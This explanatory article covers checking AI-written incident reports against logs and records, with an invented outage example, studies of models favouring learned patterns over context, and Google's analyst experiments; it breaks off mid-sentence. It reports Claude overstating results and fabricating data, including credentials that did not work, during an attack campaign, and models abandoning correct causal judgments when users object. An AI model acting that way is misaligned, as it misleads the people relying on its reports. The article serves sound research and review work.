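# Checking AI-written explanations of incidents against the records

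## What is being checked, and against what?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, now draft accounts of what happened in an incident and why. These include post-mortems of website outages, summaries of network intrusions, police reports on arrests, and explanations of what other AI systems did. The drafts tend to read well and name a plausible cause, but the logs, recordings or messages from the event may not support them, so somebody has to check the drafts against those records.

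An *incident*, in the broad sense, is an unwanted event that someone has to explain afterwards. Professional definitions are narrower. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an *event* as any observable occurrence that involves computing assets, such as a login attempt. It defines an incident as an occurrence that endangers information or information systems without lawful authority, or that violates or threatens to violate law or security policy. An outage caused by an honest configuration mistake arguably doesn't meet that definition. For AI systems, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) quotes the definition of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, which is based on harm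 to people, property, communities or the environment, to the running of critical infrastructure, or to legal rights. An *agent* is a language model that acts through tools, such as a browser or a command line, over many steps.

The *primary record* is material that the event produced or that people or machines captured at the time, such as server logs, recordings, messages and the history of configuration changes. For an agent, Ezell and colleagues want an activity log of every input and output, including the user's prompt, the web pages the agent read, its actions and its written reasoning. The *account* is the text that a person or model writes afterwards to say what happened and why. A *causal claim* is a statement in the account that one event or condition brought about another. For example, "The release set off the alarm" is a causal claim, while "The alarm went off at 14:09" only reports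 an occurrence.

### An invented outage

The following log and account are invented. An online shop's payment service has trouble one afternoon, and its log reads:

| Time | Log entry |
|---|---|
| 14:01 | Configuration change: limit on database connections, from 100 to 20 |
| 14:03 | Payment time-outs begin |
| 14:06 | Deployment of release 212 |
| 14:09 | Memory alarm |
| 14:15 | Rollback of release 212; payment time-outs continue |
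| 14:22 | Configuration change: limit on database connections, from 20 to 100 |
| 14:24 | Payment time-outs end |

An AI system receives the log and writes this account:

> Release 212 introduced a memory leak, which caused the time-outs; the rollback at 14:15 restored service.

The connection limit is the maximum number of database connections the service may have open at once. A time-out is a request that the service abandons because no answer came soon enough. A memory leak is a fault in which a program keeps reserving memory without releasing it. A rollback restores the previous version of the software.

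Engineers write accounts like this every week, in which a bad release is rolled back and everything works again. Anyone who compares this one with the recorded times will have objections.

### Where the sentence comes from

A language model takes in a text, here the log and a request to explain the outage, and computes which token (a word or piece of a word) is likely to come next. It adds a token and repeats the step on the longer text. Its choice of token depends on both the input and the numerical weights fixed by training, which reflect patterns in the training text. Many published outage reviews include a bad release and a rollback, so the model may end its explanation that way whatever the log contains. The same procedure produces sentences based on the log and sentences based on patterns from training, and the prose doesn't show which are which.

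Chance also affects what a model writes. Cisco Talos, the security research arm of the network company Cisco, tested models on drafting reports about rehearsed security incidents. It notes that a model given identical data about a breach may recommend a password reset for the whole organisation in one run and a targeted reset in another. The team also found material from one report's notes in a different report drafted in the same session, even after deleting the first set of notes from the project. The company is describing its own tests and gives no counts, so its account is evidence that these problems occur but doesn't show how often.

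*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models guess when they lack evidence because training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. Most tests penalise "I don't know", so a model tuned to do well on them learns to offer a plausible answer, like a student facing a hard exam question. If this is right, a model given an outage log with a gap in it is likely to fill the gap with a confident guess.

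None of this shows in the writing. Models learn grammar, tone and the usual format of an incident report in training, and they reproduce them whether or not the content has support. In a blind quality review at Cisco Talos, the peer reviewer remarked that one AI-generated report, made with tightly controlled prompts, had far fewer typos and grammatical errors than the average report. The same team had earlier seen models turn raw notes into polished-looking reports with significant inaccuracies. Readers also have trouble discounting the polish. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found in an experiment with 308 people that adding an explanation to a model's answer made people rely on it more, whether the answer was right or wrong. The experiment used difficult factual questions rather than incident reports, but an incident report is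 mostly explanation.

Mistakes in an AI-written incident report are also less likely to be caught afterwards. Surfing Complexity's blog post *I am dreading our LLM-written incident report future* compares these reports with other uses of the same models. AI-written code gets tested, and AI advice during an outage either helps to end the outage or doesn't. A wrong report gets no such test. It has the right form, so readers accept it, and invented connections between systems can go unnoticed. The post adds that engineers who write a report by hand have to confront whether the explanation fits the evidence, and that generating a draft skips this step. The post argues from experience and offers no data, but its point about missing feedback seems right, and it is the reason for checking the account against something outside itself.

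### Verdicts on single statements

The basic check compares one statement at a time with the record. In *Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) had three models write reports on the contents of two Android phones, then split the reports into single factual claims and labelled each one. Three of their labels matter most. The sample statements below are about the invented outage, but none comes from the AI account.

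| Verdict | Meaning | Sample statement |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The record backs the factual content of the statement | "Payment time-outs began at 14:03." |
| Unsupported | The record neither backs the statement sufficiently nor conflicts with it | "An engineer lowered the connection limit by mistake." |
| Contradicted | The record contains something incompatible, such as a different value | "The connection limit fell to 50." |

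Das and colleagues add a label for claims that go further than the evidence or drop a needed qualifier. "From 14:03 every payment timed out" would get this label, because the log records time-outs but not how many payments went through.

An unsupported claim may still be true. An engineer may have lowered the limit by mistake, but the log records only the change and its time, not who made it or what they intended. Das and colleagues similarly point out that a phone's files, metadata, timestamps and identifiers do not by themselves establish who used the device, what that person intended, or what anybody physically did. In a criminal case, the whole dispute may be about those questions, and a fluent explanation can go beyond the evidence just by changing "the file was on the phone" to "the suspect saved the file".

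### Facts, omissions and causes

An incident report can be checked in three ways. A factual check tests whether the stated facts are in the record, a completeness check tests whether the account leaves out anything important, and a causal check tests whether the named cause produced the outcome. Verdicts on statements provide only the factual check, and an account can pass one check and fail another.

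A different invented account of the same outage might read: "Payment time-outs began at 14:03. Release 212 went out at 14:06, a memory alarm followed at 14:09, and the rollback came at 14:15." The record supports every statement, but the account leaves out both changes to the connection limit, so a reader would suspect the release. Checking the four statements, however carefully, won't reveal what is missing. To check completeness, a reviewer has to start from the record and ask what the account should have included.

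Das and colleagues therefore scored omissions separately from claims. For one of the two phones, they listed 27 facts that a report ought to contain. All three models' reports included all 27, but 125 of the 547 claims in those reports were unsupported. In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025) had security analysts at Google compare human and AI summaries of real incidents, and they also counted missing details separately from factual errors.

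Every account leaves out nearly everything in the records. In *SLS-Bench* (Iakovlev, Spanring and Flechl, 2026), a test of log summaries, the log files average 56,000 entries and the model answers about 2,400 words. An account is complete if it omits nothing that mattered, and judging what mattered already requires some view of the cause. The change at 14:01 belongs in the account if it had something to do with the time-outs, but not if it only altered the colour of a button.

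In the NIST guide, analysts determine what happened in what order and which assets were involved, and they look for underlying or systemic causes as a separate task. A good log shows the order of events but usually not the cause, since it lists occurrences and a causal claim is about a relation between them. The invented log has a configuration change at 14:01 and time-outs from 14:03, but no entry that links the two. Linking them is an inference from the timing and from knowledge of how such systems work. Testing that inference means asking what would have happened without the supposed cause.

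Sometimes a record does include a cause. The tickets that Kramer and colleagues studied, which are the running files analysts keep on an incident, have a field for it, and their sample ticket lists "misconfiguration" and "weak password" there. But analysts fill that field with *suspected* root causes. Checking the ticket confirms only that an analyst suspected a weak password, so an AI summary that repeats it as fact can match the ticket without anyone having tested the claim.

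Even the people who changed a system may be unable to say what caused an incident. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, which then became excessively flattering. According to Ezell and colleagues, OpenAI could identify several training changes that had each looked beneficial, but could only hypothesize that together they had caused the problem. An incident may also have more than one cause. If hidden instructions on a web page lead an agent to send private data to a stranger (a *prompt injection*), the malicious page and the lack of a filter to catch it are both causes. An explanation that names only one of them may be accurate but still lead people to fix the wrong thing.

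### The record has faults of its own

All of these checks rely on the record, which is incomplete. A silent hardware fault may never appear in the logs, and Iakovlev and colleagues had to instruct the model that wrote their reference answers to use only what an observer of the log could see. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a browser agent whose log of screen snapshots may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session. What the people involved knew and believed may not be recorded in any file, and Surfing Complexity points out that a language model will not ask them.

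Records may also be kept only briefly, or not at all. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements to store nothing by default. An investigator who starts six weeks after an incident may have only accounts of it to work from.

The surviving records can be wrong. The first entries of the invented log are two minutes apart, and the clocks on two servers can disagree by more than that. The tools that turn raw data into readable tables also make errors. Das and colleagues ran 388 such extraction programs on one phone archive. All 388 completed successfully, but a review of the output found 17 error traces, two cases of mixed-up tables and a duplicate export. The team kept output with unresolved problems out of the evidence. A checker who doesn't exclude such output may mark statements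 as supported because they match a faulty table.

Someone can also alter a record, by accident or to hide something. The NIST guide recommends that organisations preserve the integrity and provenance of incident data, meaning that it stays unchanged and its origin is known, though it acknowledges that they won't follow formal chain-of-custody procedures for every incident. A common safeguard, which Das and colleagues used, is a cryptographic hash, a short value computed from a file's contents that in practice changes if the file does. A matching hash shows that the file hasn't changed since the hash was first computed, but not what happened before then.

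Records differ in how far they are from the event. A ticket is one step away. Analysts write down hypotheses as they work, so by the end, Kramer and colleagues note, the ticket may hold outdated or contradictory statements. In their experiment, the model received tickets and not the underlying machine logs. A summary written that way can agree with the ticket line by line and still repeat a theory that the analyst dropped an hour later. A finished summary is a further step away from the event, but researchers often check one summary against another because it takes little effort. In *SLS-Bench*, two language models compare each new summary with a reference summary and are not given the log. The scores therefore depend on the quality of the reference, as Iakovlev and colleagues acknowledge.

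## Does the explanation come from the records or from learned patterns?

The AI attributed the payment outage to release 212, but the time-outs began three minutes before the release went out. Its explanation is closer to a typical outage review than to what the log recorded.

Researchers call what a model has learned in training its *parametric knowledge*, because it is stored in the model's parameters, or weights. The text that the model receives with a request is the *context*. The two usually support the same answer. If a bad release really had caused the time-outs, a model that relied on the log and a model that ignored it would have written much the same account. The answer helps show which source the model relied on only when the log and the learned pattern disagree, so researchers who study this question deliberately create such conflicts.

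### Stories in which stress makes people happy

*Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives* (Yamin, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) tested three models from that year: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers started with causal chains, which are lists of events where each event causes the next. They had a model turn each chain into a story, with one sentence per link, and told it to make clear that the later event would not have happened without the earlier one. They then gave a model only the story, asked whether one event had caused another, directly or indirectly, and checked its answer against the chain. To check the stories themselves, some of the researchers tried to recover the chains from the text alone and succeeded for 98 per cent of a random sample of 100.

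For the stories that went against expectation, they had the model propose pairs of events in which the first normally causes the opposite of the second, such as cancer and a longer life. In one story, a stressful job leads to lack of sleep, which leads to unusual cheerfulness and then to better cognitive function, so within the story the job does increase happiness. GPT-4o did well on stories that agreed with its learned patterns but badly on stories like this one, and it got worse as the stories got longer.

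Such invented stories are odd, so the team repeated the test with CauseNet, a database of causal claims collected from Wikipedia and other web pages. Before showing the model any story, they asked it whether each cause would typically have the stated effect and whether that effect would be atypical. About 5 per cent of the relations contradicted the model's answers, for example a path from streambank erosion to higher prices. They then compared 100 stories containing such relations with 100 without any. In one version a model wrote the sentences, and in the other they came from real web pages.

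| Stories | Does the story fit the learned pattern? | Direct question | Step-by-step reasoning first | Answer read off an extracted chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a model | Yes | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Written by a model | No | 67.2% | 73.1% | 98.7% |
| Sentences from the web | Yes | 90.9% | 89.2% | 97.9% |
| Sentences from the web | No | 52.1% | 57.6% | 93.2% |

These were yes-or-no questions, so 52.1 per cent is about what random guessing would achieve. Asking the model to reason step by step added only five or six points.

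Some of the web stories are clumsily written, but that can't account for most of the drop, because the model scored 90.9 per cent on web stories that fitted the patterns it had learned. One of the clumsy stories, printed in the paper, moves from a serial bully's anger to what reads like an advertisement for secured loans.

For the last column, the model put all the events of a story into one causal chain, and the researchers read the answers off that chain. The high scores suggest that the model could extract the information from the story but didn't use it when asked the question directly. I would not apply this remedy directly to incidents, because the prompt listed the events and told the model that they formed a chain. Someone explaining an outage doesn't know in advance which log entries belong to the causal chain, and most entries don't.

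The order of events in the text also mattered. Some stories put each cause before its effect. Others used equally explicit causal wording but ran backwards, starting with a charity fundraiser, then the wine tasting that made it possible, then the art exhibition that led to the wine tasting. Accuracy was high on the forward stories but fell on the backward ones, and fell further in long chains, because the model tended to treat whatever came earlier in the text as the cause. Reading answers off an extracted chain fixed this too, but the improvement disappeared when the researchers gave the model both the chain and the story.

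### What newer models do

All three models are long outdated, and some newer results look much better. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked five more recent models questions such as who directed a certain film, each preceded by one sentence stating a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the wrong answer from the sentence 99.1 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 did so 98.4 per cent of the time. When told to answer only from the document, all five models did so essentially every time. The study is by a single independent researcher and is limited to film directors, authors and similar facts, but it covers 450 questions.

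The same models were less likely to follow a contradicting sentence once they had answered the question themselves. When Jeripity Venkata had each model answer first and showed it the contradicting sentence in the next turn, Claude followed the sentence 85.1 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 84.0 per cent and DeepSeek V3 only 53.4 per cent. Models kept their own answers more often when the subject was better known. GPT-5.5 followed the sentence 94.6 per cent of the time on obscure subjects but 71.0 per cent on famous ones. An AI system that names a suspected cause early in an investigation and reads the rest of the logs afterwards is in a similar position. It may be especially likely to keep its first answer if it blamed a bad release, which is among the best-known causes of outages.

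A log also differs from these test sentences in that it rarely states the cause, so the model has to combine the entries with what it knows about how systems work. The newer models do much worse on this kind of task. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 on questions that required combining a given premise with one piece of general knowledge. For example, if heavy rain causes deserts to expand, does it promote the growth of cacti? Under that premise it does, because cacti grow in deserts. The models scored 90 per cent or more when the premise repeated common knowledge, but close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing when it contradicted general knowledge. When the premise only added something new, such as that rain makes a boy eat vegetables (does rain improve his health?), they scored between 60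 and 75 per cent unless the researchers had trained them specially for the task.

An explicit instruction to use only the text doesn't always help either. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, first identified the answers a model gave consistently without a passage, then gave it passages that agreed or disagreed with those answers. When the task was to answer from the passage alone, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower if the passage implausibly contradicted its learned answer than if the passage agreed with it. The models had little trouble when they only had to copy out a sentence. That may explain why Jeripity Venkata found almost perfect compliance with the same kind of instruction. His documents were one sentence long and contained the answer, while the questions in *Task Matters* usually required some paraphrase or inference.

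Models fall further behind people as causal questions get harder. In *METER*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked three kinds of question about each of 4,145 short passages: what caused an event, what would follow from a new action, and what would have happened if something had been different. They kept only cause-and-effect pairs that three advanced models had all judged, without seeing the passage, to have no inherent causal link, so learned patterns offered little help.

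| | What caused it? | What would a new action do? | What if it had been different? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93.0% | 82.2% | 72.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5% | 81.9% | 73.1% |
| People | 95.8% | 92.8% | 91.0% |

The kind of mistake also changed with the type of question. When Gemini 3 Flash got a plain "what caused it" question wrong, it most often chose something true in the passage but irrelevant, such as the street a car was on when its brakes failed. On the what-if questions, about half of its mistakes were statements with no basis in the passage. *EconCausal* (2025), a test built from research findings in economics and related fields, describes a similar pattern. Models did well when the setting was explicit, but when the setting changed, they kept applying the usual direction of an effect where that direction no longer held.

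The effect has shrunk for statements that a text makes outright, but it persists where the model must infer something. It is less certain whether this holds for the models of autumn 2026. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on simulated production systems, such as greenhouses and data centres, whose output had dropped. Names, units and background stories were realistic, but the researchers assigned the causal role of each control at random, which made knowledge of the field unreliable. The models had 15 experiments to find a repair and explain the fault. GPT-6 Astra did both in 43 per cent of cases and Opus 5.5 in 17 per cent. *ACED* did not include comparison systems that behaved as an expert would expect, so its results cannot show how much of the failure came from learned patterns and how much from poor choice of experiments.

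### Inside the model

A few researchers have looked for the conflict inside the model. Jeripity Venkata summarises earlier work on *attention heads*, components that carry information from one position in the text to another. Some heads mainly retrieve what the model learned in training, and others mainly bring in information from the context.

Li and colleagues examined a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on 500 of their questions. They hand-marked the words in each passage that held the evidence, then computed saliency scores, which estimate how strongly one part of the input influences another. On "what caused it" questions, the evidence's influence on the chosen option averaged 0.169 when the model was right and 0.125 when it was wrong, while irrelevant text had more influence when it was wrong. On what-if questions, the evidence had little influence whether the model was right (0.110) or wrong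 (0.099), and the wording of the question had more than twice as much influence. The researchers suggest that the model relies on world knowledge instead for what-if questions. This is a reasonable guess, but the scores don't show what the model used in place of the evidence.

Repeating the evidence as a separate part of the prompt raised accuracy by 2.5 to 4.6 points. Sun and colleagues also found that repeating a passage improved answers meant to be based on it. These gains are modest, and a user can get them only by knowing which lines of the record are the evidence.

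This research can't yet determine whether a particular incident report came from the records or from learned patterns. Li and colleagues couldn't trace information inside GPT or Gemini, whose internals are closed to outsiders, and *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the causes of invented causal claims as insufficiently studied. An investigator has to test the model from outside, by changing its input and comparing the answers.

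### Four ways to put the question

In the payment outage example, the investigator first asks for the cause **with no record**: "An online shop's payment service had time-outs for 21 minutes one afternoon. What was the most likely cause?" The answer, say "a bad release", is the model's learned expectation for this kind of incident. Because answers vary from run to run, the investigator asks several times, each in a new session, and notes the most common answer. The new sessions matter because, given what Jeripity Venkata found about models that have already answered, a no-record question could bias everything that follows in the same conversation.

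The next step is to ask the same question **with the true record**. If the answer changes from "a bad release" to "the lower connection limit", the log had an effect. If it stays the same, either the model ignored the log or the log does point to a release. This comparison is therefore least informative in the most common case, where the usual cause is also the right one. A decent score doesn't prove that a model used the data either. When Chen and colleagues had models answer one set of causal questions with no data, Opus 5.5 got 49 per cent right, compared with 83 to 94 per cent on a smaller set when it could collect data.

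The more telling test uses **an edited record** in which a different cause is correct. Here are two edits of the outage log, with all other entries left as they were:

| Version | Entry at 14:01 | Entry at 14:22 | Best-supported cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| True log | Connection limit lowered to 20 | Connection limit back to 100 | Connection limit |
| Edit A | Firewall rule blocks traffic to the card processor | Firewall rule removed | Firewall rule |
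| Edit B | Backup starts and locks the payment tables | Backup ends and unlocks them | Backup |

The new cause must differ from the answer the model gives without the records, or the test can't distinguish a model that used the log from one that didn't. It must also be plausible, because a model shouldn't be faulted for rejecting an absurd claim. Jeripity Venkata found that Llama 4 Maverick sometimes rejected false sentences because they were absurd, such as one naming an Assyrian king as the father of a living American senator.

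And the edit has to be thorough. If a later message in the log still mentions the connection limit, the record contradicts itself. Jeripity Venkata uses this to explain why two earlier groups got such different results. Longpre and colleagues swapped names inside existing passages, and models kept their learned answer about 47 per cent of the time. Xie and colleagues used fluently written passages, and models followed them about 96 per cent of the time. He didn't test the explanation himself, but a careless edit would plausibly make a model look more stubborn than it is. (Edited logs should also carry a clear label and stay out of the case file, for obvious reasons.)

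Finally, the investigator can **reorder the entries** without changing their timestamps, for example by putting the newest first, as some log viewers do. The events and their times are the same, so the answer should be too. The backward stories are one reason to try this. Another comes from *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026), a study of AI agents that search through *telemetry*, the logs, measurements and request traces that a computer system records about itself. The agent studied often left some of the available files unexamined and tended to settle on the first anomaly it detected. If such an agent names a different cause when the files come in a different order, its answer depends partly on that order.

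The wording of the question can spoil all four tests. "Could the release have done this?" suggests an answer, and models respond to such hints. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (Chang, 2026) found that models often withdrew a correct rejection of a flawed causal claim when the user objected. In some cases, the model identified the problem with a claim in its written reasoning but still endorsed the claim in its final verdict. So the question should be neutral, and whoever scores the answers should read the reasoning as well as the final verdict.

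### Counting the answers

With enough edited records, two numbers can summarise the results. The *follow share* is the proportion of edited records for which the answer names the cause that the edit made correct. The *stay share* is the proportion for which the answer is still the no-record answer. Some answers do neither, so the two shares needn't add up to 100 per cent.

Suppose an investigator prepares 20 edited records from past outages for which the model, given no record, answered "a bad release". Given the edited records, the model names the new cause in 12 cases and still names a release in 6. It names the network in one case and declines to name a cause in the last. The follow share is 12/20, or 60 per cent, and the stay share is 6/20, or 30 per cent. The other 10 per cent of the answers do neither.

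The results should include that last group, because leaving it out would raise the share of answers that follow the edited record to 12/18, or 67 per cent. In Jeripity Venkata's experiments, DeepSeek V3 gave such answers 25.5 per cent of the time after committing to its own answer, while the other models stayed below 6 per cent. Declining to answer may be correct if the edited record leaves the cause open, but a model can also decline routinely. Chang reports that GPT-5.2 answered "conditional" in 92 per cent of his what-if cases.

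Twenty records give only rough estimates. If they are a fair sample of such outages, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 39 to 78 per cent for the follow share and about 15 to 52 per cent for the stay share. A sample this size is enough to distinguish this model from one that always follows the record, but not from one with a follow share of 70 per cent. It is also useful to repeat a few runs on unedited logs, because the shares would be meaningless if the model's answer changed without any edit.

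The six answers that stayed the same don't necessarily come from learned patterns. The edited logs still contain release 212, the memory alarm and the rollback, so a model could have arrived at the release by relying on the wrong log entries, which is the same mistake as blaming the street for the car crash. To tell the two explanations apart, the investigator deletes all three entries and asks again. If the answer still names a release as the cause, that cause isn't in the log.

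A person should score the answers if possible, since 20 answers don't take long. Sun and colleagues asked GPT-4o to grade answers against an answer key and found that GPT-4o's own knowledge interfered with its grading. One passage claimed that people can treat toothache at home with motor oil, among other things. A model summarised the passage faithfully, and the key gave home treatment as the right answer, but GPT-4o marked the summary as incorrect because the advice was dangerous. A model judge might also mark an answer as incorrect when it correctly follows an edited log to an unusual cause.

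All of this measures how a model behaves on a certain kind of record. A stay share of 30 per cent means that the explanation alone is poor evidence that the model used the log, though the explanation in any one report may still be correct.

### The case for starting from a pattern

Experienced engineers also consider the latest release first, because releases frequently break things and giving every log entry equal attention would take too long. A learned pattern summarizes past cases, and for a common kind of incident it's often the best first guess available.

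Bayes' rule combines what usually causes an outage with what the log shows. Suppose that releases cause three times as many payment outages at this shop as configuration changes do, so the odds before anyone opens the log are 3 to 1 for a release. The log then shows that the time-outs started before the release. Suppose this happens in 1 per cent of outages caused by a release, because of a wrong clock, and in 50 per cent of those caused by a configuration change. Multiplying the prior odds by the ratio of these two figures gives 3 × (0.01 / 0.50) = 0.06, or odds of about 17 to 1 for the configuration change. The engineer was right to suspect the release at first, but should now suspect the configuration change instead. If the log did not show when the time-outs began, the prior odds would stand, and "probably a release" would be a fair answer.

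A model also shouldn't follow every record. Sun and colleagues also set a task in which the model had to ignore the passage and answer from its own knowledge. GPT-5.2 got 89.2 per cent right when the passage agreed with what it knew, but 33.7 per cent when the passage was wrong but plausible. An intruder who can write to a log could exploit this. A reviewer might notice that an entry makes no sense by knowing what such logs normally look like, which is also a learned pattern.

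So I don't think the pattern itself is the fault. The fault is reporting the guess as a finding. "Releases are the most common cause of outages like this one, and we haven't yet checked the times" is honest. "Release 212 introduced a memory leak, which caused the time-outs" makes the same guess in the voice of someone who has checked. An engineer's hunch usually comes with a tone or a shrug that marks it as a hunch, and an AI draft often has no such mark. (A guess may also turn out to be right, which makes it harder to spot.)

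An answer can also follow the records and still be wrong. Some of the simulated systems in Chen and colleagues' tests produced measurements that suggested moving a control in the opposite direction from the one the repair required. Opus 5.5 found a working repair for 38 per cent of those systems and GPT-6 Astra for 56 per cent. Across all systems and models, only 55 per cent of working repairs came with a correct account of the fault.

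The payment outage could present the same problem. Suppose the database was already overloaded at 14:00, and an engineer lowered the connection limit to protect it. Suppose also that the overload caused the payment timeouts and passed at 14:22. The log would contain exactly the same entries, so a model that attributed the timeouts to the connection limit would have followed the record and still named the wrong cause.

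## What errors do AI-written incident reports contain, and how often?

Every published error rate depends on how reviewers count errors. For example, the AI system's one-sentence account of the payment outage blamed release 212. A lenient reviewer might count one error, the wrong cause, while a strict reviewer could count four: the log shows a memory alarm but no leak, the time-outs began before the release, they continued after the rollback, and the account omits both changes to the connection limit.

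### Kinds of error

The examples below are made up for the payment outage.

| Kind of error | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The account leaves out something that mattered | It never mentions the configuration change at 14:01 |
| Invention | The account adds something with no basis in the record | "The payment team phoned the card processor at 14:12." |
| Contradiction | The record shows otherwise | "The time-outs lasted an hour." |
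| Wrong actor | The account credits an action to the wrong person or system | "The rollback raised the connection limit again." |
| Wrong order | The account puts events in the wrong sequence | "The time-outs began after release 212 went out." |
| Unsupported causal link | The account connects two events that the record doesn't connect | "The lower connection limit set off the memory alarm." |
| Abandoned hypothesis | The account presents as the finding an idea that investigators dropped | "The cause was release 212", which the engineers stopped suspecting after the rollback |
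| Excess certainty | The account is surer than the record allows | "The lower connection limit was the only cause." |

These kinds of error overlap. An account that puts events in the wrong order also contradicts the record, and an abandoned hypothesis is usually an unsupported causal link that somebody once had reason to suspect. But reviewers find them in different ways. They can find an invented claim by searching the record for support, but to catch an abandoned hypothesis they have to read on to see whether the investigators dropped it.

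### Google's experiments with security analysts

The best evidence on incident reports comes from experiments Kramer and colleagues ran at Google between July and December 2024. They picked 50 closed incidents from 2022 and 2023, ten from each of five common categories. Incidents that old were unlikely to have been investigated with the help of a language model. The researchers gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash each ticket without the human analyst's final summary and asked for a new summary in two or three sentences. They told the model to stick to facts and make no assumptions.

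Eighteen security analysts took part, 12 of them with more than ten years' experience. In the first experiment, 15 analysts read tickets and compared two summaries of each, the human original and one by Gemini, labelled only A and B. They had to pick the better summary and explain why. They chose the human one in 128 of 211 comparisons (61 per cent).

The researchers then sorted the explanations by the problems they mentioned. In 73 comparisons (35 per cent), analysts complained that the AI summary omitted important details, and in 89 (42 per cent) they complained that it got facts wrong.

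| Type of incident | Preferred the human summary | AI summary omitted details | AI summary had factual errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware on an employee's device | 79% | 62% | 40% |
| Break-in to a cloud system | 67% | 23% | 51% |
| Exposed password or key | 60% | 38% | 43% |
| Hijacked computers mining cryptocurrency | 49% | 26% | 42% |
| Phishing | 49% | 24% | 34% |

Malware summaries did badly mainly because of missing detail. The differences in factual errors between the types are small enough to be chance.

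Many of the errors analysts described fit the table of error kinds. One AI summary credited a support engineer with telling a user to change their credentials, but in the ticket the security analyst had recommended this to the engineer. Another gave the incident's codename as the name of the malware. A third implied that security software had blocked the malware before it ran, although the first stage had run. One summary stated a guess about how a key had leaked, and another claimed that a project's owner was working to improve security, which the ticket didn't mention. An analyst also noted that a summary had left out the reassuring fact that there was no evidence anyone had used an exposed key.

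The 42 per cent is the share of comparisons in which an analyst mentioned a factual error, not the share of AI summaries that contained one. Each of the 50 AI summaries appeared in about four comparisons, so one bad summary could count several times. The analysts were explaining a preference and were not told to list every error, so they may have left some out. The category includes both statements that the ticket contradicted and statements that it did not support.

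Part of the 35 per cent figure for omissions may reflect the instructions more than the model. The prompt asked for very short summaries without technical words, code or dates, and some analysts then complained about missing technical details. In 87 comparisons (41 per cent), analysts praised the AI summary for including relevant details, many of which the human summary lacked. Human summaries often left things out, but analysts questioned their facts in only 9 comparisons (4 per cent). One analyst accused a human summary of "hallucinations", apparently believing that an AI had written it.

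### When analysts edited the drafts

In the second experiment, 15 analysts wrote summaries of incidents that were new to them. They started some from a blank page and others from an AI draft. They reported correcting factual errors at least "somewhat" in 33 of the 75 AI drafts (44 per cent), a rate that Kramer and colleagues consider in line with the first experiment. Another 11 drafts needed "a little" correction, and including them raises the figure to 59 per cent. Analysts found nothing to correct in 27 drafts and gave no answer for four.

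Half of the drafts needed changes to 27 per cent or more of their text. Editing a draft took 250 seconds on average and writing from scratch took 310, but with so few summaries the difference could be chance. Google (2024) had earlier claimed on its security blog that generative AI let it write summaries 51 per cent faster. The experiment didn't confirm a gain that large, but the analysts had to learn about each incident first, which may have masked one. Someone who had just investigated the incident wouldn't need that time. One participant complained that when the AI made things up, checking and fixing the draft took longer than writing a new summary.

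Two analysts who had not taken part in the earlier experiments then compared the 75 edited drafts with the original human summaries. They preferred the edited draft in 116 of 150 comparisons (77 per cent), preferred the original in 17 (11 per cent), and rated the two about equal in the other 17.

AI help may not explain all of this reversal. The original authors wrote their summaries during normal work, perhaps in a hurry, and Kramer and colleagues mention time pressure as a possible confounder. The analysts who edited the drafts were paid participants with written instructions on what a good summary contains. The final experiment didn't include the summaries that these participants wrote from a blank page, which would have made a fairer comparison. The two judges also chose the better text without counting errors, so their preference doesn't show how many false statements remained after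 editing.

The study has other limits. Google had released newer models by the time the paper came out in August 2025. All the incidents came from one company, and the five categories cover only about half of what its analysts investigate.

The most important limit is that the tickets already contained the analysts' reasoning. Gemini only had to condense their conclusions, and it still got facts wrong. A model working from machine logs has to reach the conclusions itself, so it has more chances to make mistakes. But a newer model would probably do better with the same tickets. Because these differences have opposite effects on the expected error rate, the 42 per cent is a poor forecast for a report that a current model writes from logs.

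### Reports on break-ins

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described attackers who had used the company's model, Claude, to carry out much of an operation against technology companies and government agencies. The attackers depended on Claude's reports of what it had achieved, but according to Anthropic, Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* quotes a passage in which Anthropic says Claude claimed, among other things, to have obtained login credentials that didn't work.

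The company says only "frequently" and "occasionally" instead of giving rates, and it is describing its own product. Still, the case concerns real intrusions and a much newer model than Gemini 1.5 Flash. It also involved claims that were unusually easy to check, since anyone can test a password by trying to log in.

*DeepFaith* (Phan, Nguyen and Bauschert, 2026) gives rates for unsupported claims. The researchers ran simulated attacks on a test network, where an automated defence system estimated how far each attack had progressed and chose a response. A language model then turned that system's output into a report for human analysts. With a plain prompt, 32 per cent of the claims in the reports had no match in the defence system's output. The share fell to 8 per cent after the researchers organised the evidence into labelled fields, told the model to avoid unsupported claims, and had a program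 send back reports with too many of them.

They also sorted the errors in 200 reports by kind:

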